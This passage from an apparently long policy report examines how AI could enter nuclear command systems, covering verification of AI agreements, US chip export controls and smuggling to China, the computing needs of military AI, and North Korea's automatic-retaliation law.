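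A firebreak can protect a state from its own software even if no one else can see it, but it works less well as proof to a rival. If the barrier is also software, inspectors have the same trouble confirming what it does, and the state could remove it after they leave. A hardware barrier, like the one-way link, would be easier to show them.

That leaves intelligence and whistleblowers, who could in principle reveal a breach at any point from warning to targeting. They don't need the suspect government's cooperation, and they have exposed weapons programmes before. The outside world learned about important parts of Iraq's programmes only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. But other governments can't rely on such defections, and the few people who knew about a software change would be among the most carefully vetted in the country. A government that learned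 of a breach from a spy might also not tell the other members of the agreement, in order to protect the spy.

### Checking chips and data centres

Researchers have made more progress on verifying agreements about very large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which states first declare how they use their large data centres. A verifier checks that the declared work produced the declared models and that those models follow the rules. The verifier then looks for undeclared work, in the spare capacity of known data centres or in hidden ones. Six kinds of evidence could help, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues think that each could eventually be enough, largely on its own, to verify compliance.

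| Kind of evidence | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Traces of what each chip has run | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and technical problems remain |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | More computing than the state has declared | Verifiers probably need their own trusted computers to analyse the results |
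| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | Other parties find it hard to check |

Baker and colleagues warn that a state could probably evade the technical methods until much more research is done. Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world instead of monitoring every chip. Verifiers would still have to analyse the recordings to work out how the state uses its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks on exported chips could be a trial run for such agreements.

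Checking such a limit is plausible because AI data centres are large. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. According to its notes, large data centres should be straightforward to verify because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. Chips are harder to track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares them with nuclear material, which is also expensive and comes from a few suppliers. Unlike chips, though, nuclear material gives off radiation that border guards can detect.

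In his 2023 study, Baker argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI training would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. The strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, and each of these systems grew out of a weaker one. Baker's optimism does not contradict Lin, because it concerns the training of models on thousands of specialised chips, while Lin is asking what a particular computer in a military command does.

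The later study by Baker and colleagues covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. The researchers acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. In a hypothetical example, a run on 5,000 chips for 90 days uses 450,000 chip-days, while training a program to classify missile tracks might need eight chips for a week, or 56 chip-days. If verifiers could account for 99% of the large run, the remaining 1% would be 4,500 chip-days, enough to train the small program 80 times.

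A language model that advises leaders takes a lot of computing to train, so verifiers might know it exists. But a military could run a copy of an existing model on a few chips in a secure building. Baker and colleagues think network taps and security features on chips might one day track even small uses of the most advanced models, provided the chips had those features. No nuclear-armed state is likely to accept foreign monitoring devices on the computers in its command bunkers.

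Chip-based verification could be more useful for limits on AI targeting. A system that constantly combined data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors to track every enemy submarine might need a large data centre, which verifiers might notice. They would then have to show that it was tracking submarines rather than forecasting the weather, so they would again face the problem of reading code.

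### When nobody can check

If states can't verify a limit, they can still restrain themselves. Lin's six tests for a use of AI, such as whether people have time to review the output, are meant for this kind of self-restraint. He thinks a use makes more sense the more tests it passes, though he doesn't combine them into a score.

A government can apply these tests without anyone else's consent, and it has a selfish reason to, since it would suffer from its own accidents. But the tests cover only those accidents, not the threat to other states. Software that searches for enemy submarines could pass most of the tests, because analysts would have time to review its findings, the navy could manage if it failed, and a mistake in peacetime might only waste a patrol. It would still be one of the most dangerous uses of AI, because if it worked, a rival would fear losing its second strike. Lin treats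 this threat to other states separately, and it is the one he thinks agreements won't work for.

War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposed in 2024 that states set a ceiling on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch. The idea comes from nuclear power regulation. American regulators used to prescribe specific safety features for reactors. In 1975 they began to estimate how likely a chain of failures was to cause an accident, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Engineers could then choose how to meet the benchmark.

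A ceiling would cover the whole launch system, with or without AI, so nobody would need to define AI. If it counted launches that a leader orders because of a false warning, it would also cover a danger that a "human in the loop" rule misses. But the probability is hard to measure. The nine nuclear-armed states have roughly 500 years of combined experience and no known accidental launch. That record can't rule out a rate of 0.6% per state per year, which is 6,000 times higher than one in a million. Even at that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of no accident in 500 years.

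Engineers would therefore have to calculate the risk from the system's parts, which works only if they know how failures are connected. Suppose two warning sensors each give a false alarm once in 1,000 years, and the state launches only if both do so in the same year. If the faults are independent, this happens about once in a million years. But if a single mistake can trigger false alarms in both sensors, as the training tape did in 1979, and this happens once in 10,000 years, the risk is about 100 times higher. Shanahan notes that no existing model or simulation captures the whole of nuclear command in a crisis. A ceiling would still help engineers compare two designs and reject the worse one, but a rival could not check the number.

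Other proposals limit what a state does with AI rather than what software it has. The Straits Times reports suggestions from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit red lines against AI that decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems on its own.

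A state might notice an attack on its command network without seeing the attacker's code, which makes this red line easier to monitor than a ban on software. But the state would notice only once the attack had begun, and it couldn't easily tell whether a person had approved the attack. A rule against any cyberattack on nuclear command, by people or machines, would avoid the second problem, but military planners might be unwilling to give up such attacks altogether.

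Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, similar to the channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. A hotline only helps if somebody answers, and Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks that they wait for a decision from the top leadership, which can take days, while an automated cyber exchange might leave only minutes to talk. The government receiving the call also has to believe a caller who blames a malfunction, which is difficult because an attacker would give the same explanation. A sealed log might make an honest explanation more convincing if the two sides had agreed in advance how to read it.

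More ambitious plans would place AI under formal arms control, in the hope that states can negotiate limits on it much as they did on nuclear weapons. Lin cites *AI and Nuclear Decisions: Toward an Arms Control Framework*, which Haleema Saadia and three colleagues published in 2025, as an example. His objection applies to any framework that depends on knowing what a rival's software does, but much less to rules about crews, wiring and the time leaders have to decide.

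The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* argues that states can reduce their nuclear stockpiles, but AI is already too widespread for the same approach. It favours longer decision times, better crisis communications and reviews of how systems could fail. Giving up launch on warning would give leaders more time. Other governments can't see whether a state has given it up, but they can see some of the weapons that make launch on warning more or less likely. For instance, satellites can confirm that a state has emptied or destroyed its missile silos. China has recently built new ones.

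## Can export controls keep AI out of nuclear systems?

Export controls probably can't keep AI out of a nuclear-armed state's command system, because software that classifies missile tracks or advises a leader can run on a handful of chips. The controls can make projects that need a lot of computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions, slower and more expensive. Part of their appeal is that a government can refuse to sell computers to a rival without needing to inspect its command bunkers.

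American export controls matter most because American companies design most of the world's best AI chips. These controls do not limit AI in American nuclear systems, and Britain and France can normally buy the same chips without a licence. The controls mainly target China but also restrict Russia and North Korea.

### Goods, buyers and uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. A company may need a licence because of what it is selling, who is buying, or what the buyer will do with the product.

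The United States lists restricted goods by technical thresholds, so a fast chip may need a licence for a country where a slower one doesn't. It also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of companies, universities and laboratories, and selling even an ordinary American processor to many of them requires a licence. End-use rules apply when the seller knows the buyer has a forbidden purpose, such as developing nuclear weapons. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, even after they are inside a foreign server.

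Companies can still export restricted goods if they get a licence. The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023) cites an investigation that found the United States had approved 94% of the licences required to export restricted goods to China.

An end-use rule could forbid any sale of chips for AI in nuclear command. But the seller would have to know about that use, and the same chip can run a weather forecast, a chatbot or a missile-warning program. The controls therefore depend mostly on who the buyer is and how powerful the chips are.

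### Chip controls on China since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. The Commerce Department said at the time that China used advanced computing to produce weapons of mass destruction and to make military decisions faster and more accurate. Preventing its use in military decisions would come close to keeping AI out of command systems, although the department did not single out nuclear command.

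| Date | American step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Tightens controls on China's production of advanced chips |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for large amounts of rented computing in other countries |

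Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, created the slower chips by reducing how fast its A100 chip exchanges data, and sold them as the A800. The December 2024 rules concerned chips that China could use in "advanced weaponry" as well as AI, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024).

Donald Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 by announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip now two generations behind Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could ship no more than half as many H200s to China as to American customers, laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first, and buyers had to screen their own customers.

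This trade has since stalled. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, then said on 17 November, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a lack of Chinese orders, but Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Chinese companies evidently wanted more of the chips than their government would let in.

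On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted the renting of computing time on American chips abroad, which earlier rules had mostly left alone. A Chinese company had been able to rent time on chips in Malaysia, for example, without importing any. The department had previously advised that selling computing time was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

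The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) again lists weapons of mass destruction, which advanced AI could make more effective, among the official reasons for chip controls. It also lists conventional weapons, spying, cyberattacks and disinformation. Nuclear weapons have therefore been one of several reasons for the controls throughout.

In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, software agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app. It also exempts technology that is already public, such as open-source models. China says that preventing misuse is one of its aims, but under this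 exemption a foreign military could still download publicly available Chinese models.

### The weapons laboratory

The China Academy of Engineering Physics designs and maintains China's nuclear weapons. It was one of the first Chinese institutions that the United States put on the Entity List, in 1997. In June 2020 the Commerce Department added ten bodies that the academy owned or ran, along with 17 aliases.

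The academy kept buying American chips anyway. In January 2023, Lin and Strumpf reported in *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that it had done so at least a dozen times in two and a half years, according to its own procurement documents. In November 2020, for example, it asked for computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, including four V100s, high-end chips for analysing large amounts of data.

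Most of the sellers were small Chinese companies. Many of the chips were ordinary office and gaming products, and anybody could buy versions of them on Taobao, one of China's biggest shopping sites. Nvidia said no company could monitor where millions of personal computers end up. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, called the restrictions "insanely difficult to enforce" overseas.

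This was mainly a failure of the buyer list. An American company could legally sell a gaming card to a Chinese shop, because the card needed no licence, and the shop could then resell it to a laboratory that did need one. The Register reports that some gaming cards contain the same chip as Nvidia's data-centre products. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies suggested that distributors should not sell such technology when they don't know the end user. That rule would have blocked more of the academy's purchases, but also a great many harmless ones.

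How much the chips helped China's nuclear weapons is harder to judge. Lin and Strumpf found at least 34 of the academy's research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Experts judged at least seven relevant to maintaining a nuclear stockpile. Six concerned inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers set off small fusion reactions like those in a hydrogen bomb. States that no longer test their weapons use such experiments to check the computer programs that predict how a warhead will behave. The seventh paper was about fluid dynamics and explosions.

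The academy's purchases relate to the design and upkeep of warheads, which affect China's nuclear strength but not who decides to use the weapons, so they are not evidence of AI in its nuclear command. Most of the purchases were small, and none included chips from the previous two years. The academy's experience is more useful as a test of enforcement, because the United States had singled it out for 25 years over its nuclear weapons work and it could still buy chips from a shop.

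The academy's scientists also worked with Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou with Intel processors. The United States did not restrict exports to the centre that runs it until 2015, after concluding that researchers had used the machine for work on nuclear explosions. It restricted exports to several other Chinese supercomputing centres in 2021.

### What the Chinese military has bought since

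The purchases continued under the newer and broader controls. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a June report by the business intelligence company WireScreen, covers more than 3,800 procurement records from China's military and government between 2019 and 2025. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 of them, more than any other model, even though the United States had banned its sale to China in October 2022. The H100, a faster chip under the same ban, appeared in 58.

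The buyers included the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. But the Rocket Force also has a large conventional arsenal, and WireScreen's summary doesn't link its purchases to nuclear weapons. In *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, Thubron reports a closer link in another group of records, from units that simulate nuclear explosions. A procurement record may show only that a unit asked for a chip, so these figures overstate the number of successful purchases by an unknown amount.

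Some requests describe the intended use. In May 2025, for example, a Chinese military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to infrared and electromagnetic sensors, with the help of language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found the request among thousands of procurement documents. Such modelling could help infrared warning satellites recognise missiles, but it could equally help to recognise aircraft, and the request doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

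The most recent case is from October 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does missile research and has been on the US Entity List since 2001, bought two H200 chips from a Chinese supplier for about $123,000, according to Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The chips were for its management school. The university also rented time on others through five contracts, and it published its purchases on its own website.

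### Estimates of smuggling

Military buyers can find these chips partly because so many have reached China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these H100-equivalents, and the rest of the median estimate is an allowance for what investigators missed. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives a higher estimate, putting the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts that to roughly 1.5 million chips if they are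 recent models.

Trade statistics offer partial evidence of chip smuggling to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers the gap consistent with smuggling. The gap isn't proof, because countries often record the same trade differently, but recording differences alone are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

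The amounts in court cases are much smaller. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men over a scheme in which an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026) warns against confusing these two amounts, since the larger one covers all the servers the intermediary bought.

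All of these estimates cover only chips that crossed the border. Smuggled chips and chips rented in other countries together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing, according to Grunewald (2026) in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. This helps explain why the Commerce Department turned its attention to rentals in November.

### Where is the chip, and who is using it?

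Members of both parties in Congress want companies to track their chips after selling them. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. Network delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is. All of mainland China is more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a server in Singapore could confirm that a chip sold to a data centre there had not moved to China.

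A location check would work well against large-scale smuggling. If 5,000 chips sold to one company all stopped responding, officials would know whom to question. The check would be less effective against a single server in a command bunker, because a military would keep that server off the internet and the lack of a response would not reveal its location. The checks also would not find the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China.

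A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, so the November rule relies on customer checks. Data centres must find out who owns the companies that rent their chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to share this information, its supplier must assume the worst. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the United States can't enforce its existing policies or learn how companies get around them.

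The rule applies only above a threshold, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. A customer who rents one eight-chip server uses about 1% of that. The threshold makes sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models abroad, but most of the nuclear uses of AI discussed so far would fall well below it.

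American rules have even less effect on rentals inside China. The logistics branch of the Chinese military agreed to buy about $2.8 million of computing time from a Chinese provider, according to WireScreen. The military sends its work to chips in a commercial data centre, so the rental involves no shipment that customs officers could seize.

### How much computing would a nuclear use need?

Nvidia says the reported military purchases of its chips are too small to matter. A spokesperson said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. That is a fair description of the scale needed to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models in the world). The first data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI has more than 220,000 chips.

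A program that classifies missile tracks is much smaller than a large language model. ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million parameters. One H100 chip can train it on 1.3 million photographs in less than a day, and the trained program runs on a laptop. Software for radar or infrared data might need to be several times larger, but not thousands of times larger.

Language models are bigger, but running one takes far less computing than training it. The DeepSeek model that the Chinese laboratory wanted to use has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold the model, and the laboratory had asked for sixteen. DeepSeek's largest model at the time had 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a single server with eight H200s.

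Companies that sell chatbots need huge numbers of chips partly because millions of people use the chatbots at once, while a command centre might have a few dozen users.

| Task | Rough computing needed | What chip controls could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 100,000 chips or more for months | Delay it, perhaps by years |
| Constantly tracking submarines across an ocean | Unknown, perhaps a large data centre | Delay it |
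| Simulating a nuclear explosion in detail | A supercomputer | Make it slower or less precise |
| Adapting an existing language model | One server with eight chips | Very little |
| Running a model with 70 billion parameters | Two H100s | Very little |
| Training a small image classifier | One chip for a day | Almost nothing |

If American enforcement had stopped 99% of the smuggling in Epoch AI's median estimate, 6,600 H100-equivalents would still have gotten through, enough for 825 servers with eight chips each. A government that gave its nuclear forces first claim on them would have far more than it needed for warning software and a few advisory models, though a company couldn't train a frontier model with that many chips.

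China's military does seem to run mostly small AI projects. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 of its requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024. Most had fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Some were for tools to support commanders' decisions and to detect American ships and submarines. These requests were public and probably for experiments, so a secret system that tracks submarines around the clock could be much larger.

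### Models that anyone can download

Export controls on chips are less effective because militaries don't have to train their own language models. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release many open-weight models, which means they publish the models' parameters. A military can download one, disconnect the computer from the internet and adapt the model with its own documents. The developer can't withdraw the model or see what the military does with it.

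McFaul and Bresnick found Chinese military units doing this with models from several companies. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted one for a system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. None of these requests was about nuclear weapons, but staff also summarise intelligence and compare images before a nuclear decision.

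Governments have done little to restrict AI models that anybody can download. The Biden administration issued a licence requirement for the parameters of some advanced closed models in January 2025, but it didn't apply to downloadable ones. The United States never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. China's draft also exempts open-source technology. A new restriction could only cover future models, because thousands of people already have copies of existing ones.

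### The case for buying time

Supporters of controls can accept most of this and still defend them. McFaul and Bresnick argue that the Chinese military takes its best models from commercial companies, and that those companies have trained many of them on American-designed chips. If controls slow DeepSeek down, the military gets its next model later. This is true even if the military can run the model on a small server with eight chips, because a company still needs thousands of chips to train a better one.

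There is some evidence that the controls make buying chips slower and more expensive. WireScreen found failed tenders, shortages at suppliers and growing use of shell companies. John Costello, who wrote its report, thinks American intelligence can also learn something about the buyers from these workarounds. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. He has an interest in saying so, but Chinese companies' demand for H200s suggests that domestic chips are not yet as good.

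A delay of a few years would be valuable if governments used the time to agree on human control of launch decisions or to make their submarines harder to find. Delaying AI targeting would probably help stability more than delaying AI warning. The United States has good reason to want China's warning software to work well, because a Chinese false alarm could end with missiles landing on American cities. Chip controls can't be limited to targeting, so any delay they cause would affect warning software too.

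### Domestic chips and lost trust

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that export controls would lead China to build its own chip industry and stop depending on American technology. Nvidia stood to gain from more sales, but other evidence partly supports him. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, said in September 2026 that its next chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) reports that Nvidia says China already has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use".

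China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls can't be the only cause of its push to build one, but they probably made the goal more urgent. When the United States offered to sell H200s again, Beijing kept most of them out to protect domestic chipmakers, so lifting the controls now might not bring back the old dependence. Training a model on Chinese chips still usually takes more time and engineering, according to an analyst quoted by Head Topics. The extra work is a serious handicap for a frontier laboratory but a minor one for a military that wants to run a small classifier.

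The effect on trust is harder to measure. Chinese researchers already fear that American AI will find China's missiles and make a first strike tempting. Export controls meant to keep the United States ahead in AI give them another reason for that fear, and China could respond by building more warheads or becoming readier to launch on warning. No public evidence shows that chip controls have caused either. But because the controls barely affect AI in Chinese warning centres, they would do more harm than good if they made China rely on those centres more.

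So far the dispute hasn't stopped the two governments from talking about AI. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November 2026, the day after the new American rule. Two days later Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of the meeting called for more coordination to keep AI under human control and didn't mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both governments seem able to separate the two subjects, at least while their leaders want good relations. China was less willing to separate arms control from other disputes when it suspended arms control consultations because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

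A treaty on large AI models would be harder to verify if Chinese data centres switched to Huawei chips. Several proposals for checking data centres rely on security features inside the chips, and the United States can require those features only in chips that its own companies design. China would have to agree to build similar features into its own chips, and American inspectors would have to trust them.

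## What could a rogue actor do?

North Korea has the strongest motive of any rogue actor to arrange automatic nuclear retaliation, but it could do so without AI by recording an order in advance. Armed groups and criminals have no nuclear weapons to automate, so they could only try to deceive or disrupt a state that has them. An official or contractor who brings AI into nuclear work without approval is a less dramatic but probably more likely danger. International bans and export controls do little to restrain any of these actors.

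### What North Korea's laws say

North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. If a hostile attack endangers the nuclear command system, the law says "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan "decided in advance" (38 North, *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, 2022). This clause could apply while Kim Jong Un is still alive and before any nuclear weapon has exploded. It doesn't specify who or what must judge that the danger is real.

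Analysts read "automatically" in two ways. 38 North thinks it probably means that military units would carry out an order Kim had prepared in advance. The same law gives a command organisation appointed by Kim a role in the whole process from decision to launch, which suggests that people stay involved. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, argues in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that the clause more likely describes something like Russia's Perimeter. Lee also thinks North Korea will probably try to build such a system in the long term. But the Soviet Perimeter kept a duty crew in a bunker, so even a faithful copy would leave the last step to people.

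North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026. Article 89 now gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate the authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation, according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the government put the text online in November.

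Some coverage conflates the two documents. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* presents the "automatically and immediately" wording as a recent revision, although it is four years old. Article 89 concerns delegating authority to people, and a government would have less need to do that if it already had a machine to exercise that authority. Still, Kwon (2026) reports in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* that Park Won-gon of Ewha Womans University thinks the new framework could allow an automatic nuclear response if Kim cannot decide.

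It is also unclear how much the amendment changed. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegation, while 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the arrangement has most likely existed for years. Nobody outside the country knows whether Kim has delegated anything.

### Why a fail-deadly system might appeal to Kim

Kim's arsenal is small. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads, according to Malay Mail's *Kim plans more powerful ICBMs, AI attack systems and drones* (2026). *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) puts the total at 60 to 100. South Korea has openly planned precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and leadership. If such strikes destroyed 90% of 60 weapons, the remaining six could still devastate several cities, but only if somebody ordered their use. An attacker could therefore gain more by killing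 Kim than by finding the last six weapons, and a fail-deadly system would remove that advantage.

Attacks on Iran's leaders probably sharpened this fear. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea in Seoul, told The News that "Iran was the wake-up call", because American and Israeli strikes quickly killed most of the country's leadership. The 2022 law came before those strikes, but experts already saw a fear of "decapitation" behind it when it passed, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*.

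The study behind 38 North's 2022 article describes five ways Kim could make sure his forces retaliate, none of which requires AI.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main risk for Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out an order he prepared in advance | An attack that stops the order disarms the country |
| Devolution | A named successor takes over | The successor becomes a rival, or decides not to retaliate |
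| Delegation | Commanders work out the details of a strike he has already ordered | He gives the order too late or too early |
| Pre-delegation | The military may launch if it loses contact with him | Badly informed officers start a nuclear war |
| Hybrid | Commanders control short-range weapons and Kim keeps the rest | The same mistakes, limited to those units |

### Why he might still refuse a machine

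Kim has replaced his senior commanders much more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests that he doesn't trust them. Such a dictator might prefer a machine to generals, but a recorded order gives him most of the same benefit. With a recorded order, he doesn't have to name an heir or give his generals any discretion, and there is no software that could misfire while he is alive.

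An automatic retaliation system would also weaken Kim's control in peacetime. It could retaliate at once only if the warheads were already on the missiles and the missiles were ready to fire, and keeping them that way all year would give a plotter ready weapons to seize. 38 North expects an automatic arrangement to come with tight physical controls, such as storing warheads and missiles in different places under separate chains of command. Kim could bring them together in a crisis.

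A machine would also have trouble recognizing the attack Kim fears most, which might be a few conventional missiles aimed at a bunker. Perimeter was designed to detect nuclear explosions, which have few innocent explanations, but this machine would have to infer Kim's death from something like a local blast and a dead telephone line. Lee notes that North Korea's early warning system is weak, so the machine would have little other evidence to check.

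Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kim's links to his forces fail for an innocent reason once a year, and that the software recognises 99% of these failures as harmless. The software would then have a 1% chance each year of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Kim would be unlikely to survive that war, so he has a selfish reason to keep a person in the launch chain.

Kim also gains from publishing the law, because North Korea's enemies have to take the threat seriously whether or not any machine exists. In the survey of British members of parliament, an automated threat made some of them more willing to back down. Kim may therefore prefer to leave the word "automatically" vague.

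Kim therefore seems more likely to prepare an order in advance than to let an AI decide whether to launch, though this is a judgment about his interests. Cheon concludes in *DPRK's NC3 System* that many questions about North Korea's nuclear command system remain unanswered. A leader might reason differently if he became convinced that an attack would kill both him and everyone who could send his order.

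### What North Korea can do with AI

Kim Jong Un clearly wants AI in his weapons. At a party congress in February 2026 he announced plans for attack systems that use it, and in September he toured munitions factories and called for more AI and automation, as *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades* (Reddy, 2026) reports. In October North Korea demonstrated small AI models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles, according to *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* (Kim Sang-bae).

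The closest link to nuclear weapons is a large rocket launcher that Kim presented on 18 February. He said it used AI to improve its accuracy and could carry nuclear warheads. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026* (2026) could not confirm the launcher's features. North Korea showed 50 of the launchers with five tubes each, enough for 250 rockets. That is at least two and a half times the country's estimated number of warheads, so most of the rockets would have to carry conventional explosives. Even if Kim's claim is true, it is about the weapon's accuracy, not the decision to fire it.

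North Korea's known AI hardware is old. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy examined AI papers that North Korean researchers published in foreign journals between 2023 and 2026. ETtoday, a Taiwanese news site, reports that the researchers used Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070 and a Qualcomm smartphone processor, which all went on sale between 2016 and 2018, for face recognition, speech synthesis and tracking objects in video. The institute thinks the chips were bought second-hand or came through other countries. North Korea also has a home-grown chatbot, "Fountain of Wisdom", which refuses to answer social and political questions (Morales, 2026, *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*).

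Old chips would be enough for several nuclear uses. A single P100 could train a small image classifier in roughly a week. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so it would fit in the 8 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 2070. North Korea is shorter of data, electricity and sensors than of chips, and better chips would not help it detect an attack that its radars did not pick up.

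### Can outsiders stop North Korea?

A treaty would probably not constrain North Korea. In 2025 it voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and against two broader texts, one on military AI and one on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and expelled the last international nuclear inspectors in 2009, so nobody could visit its command sites to check a promise to keep AI out of them.

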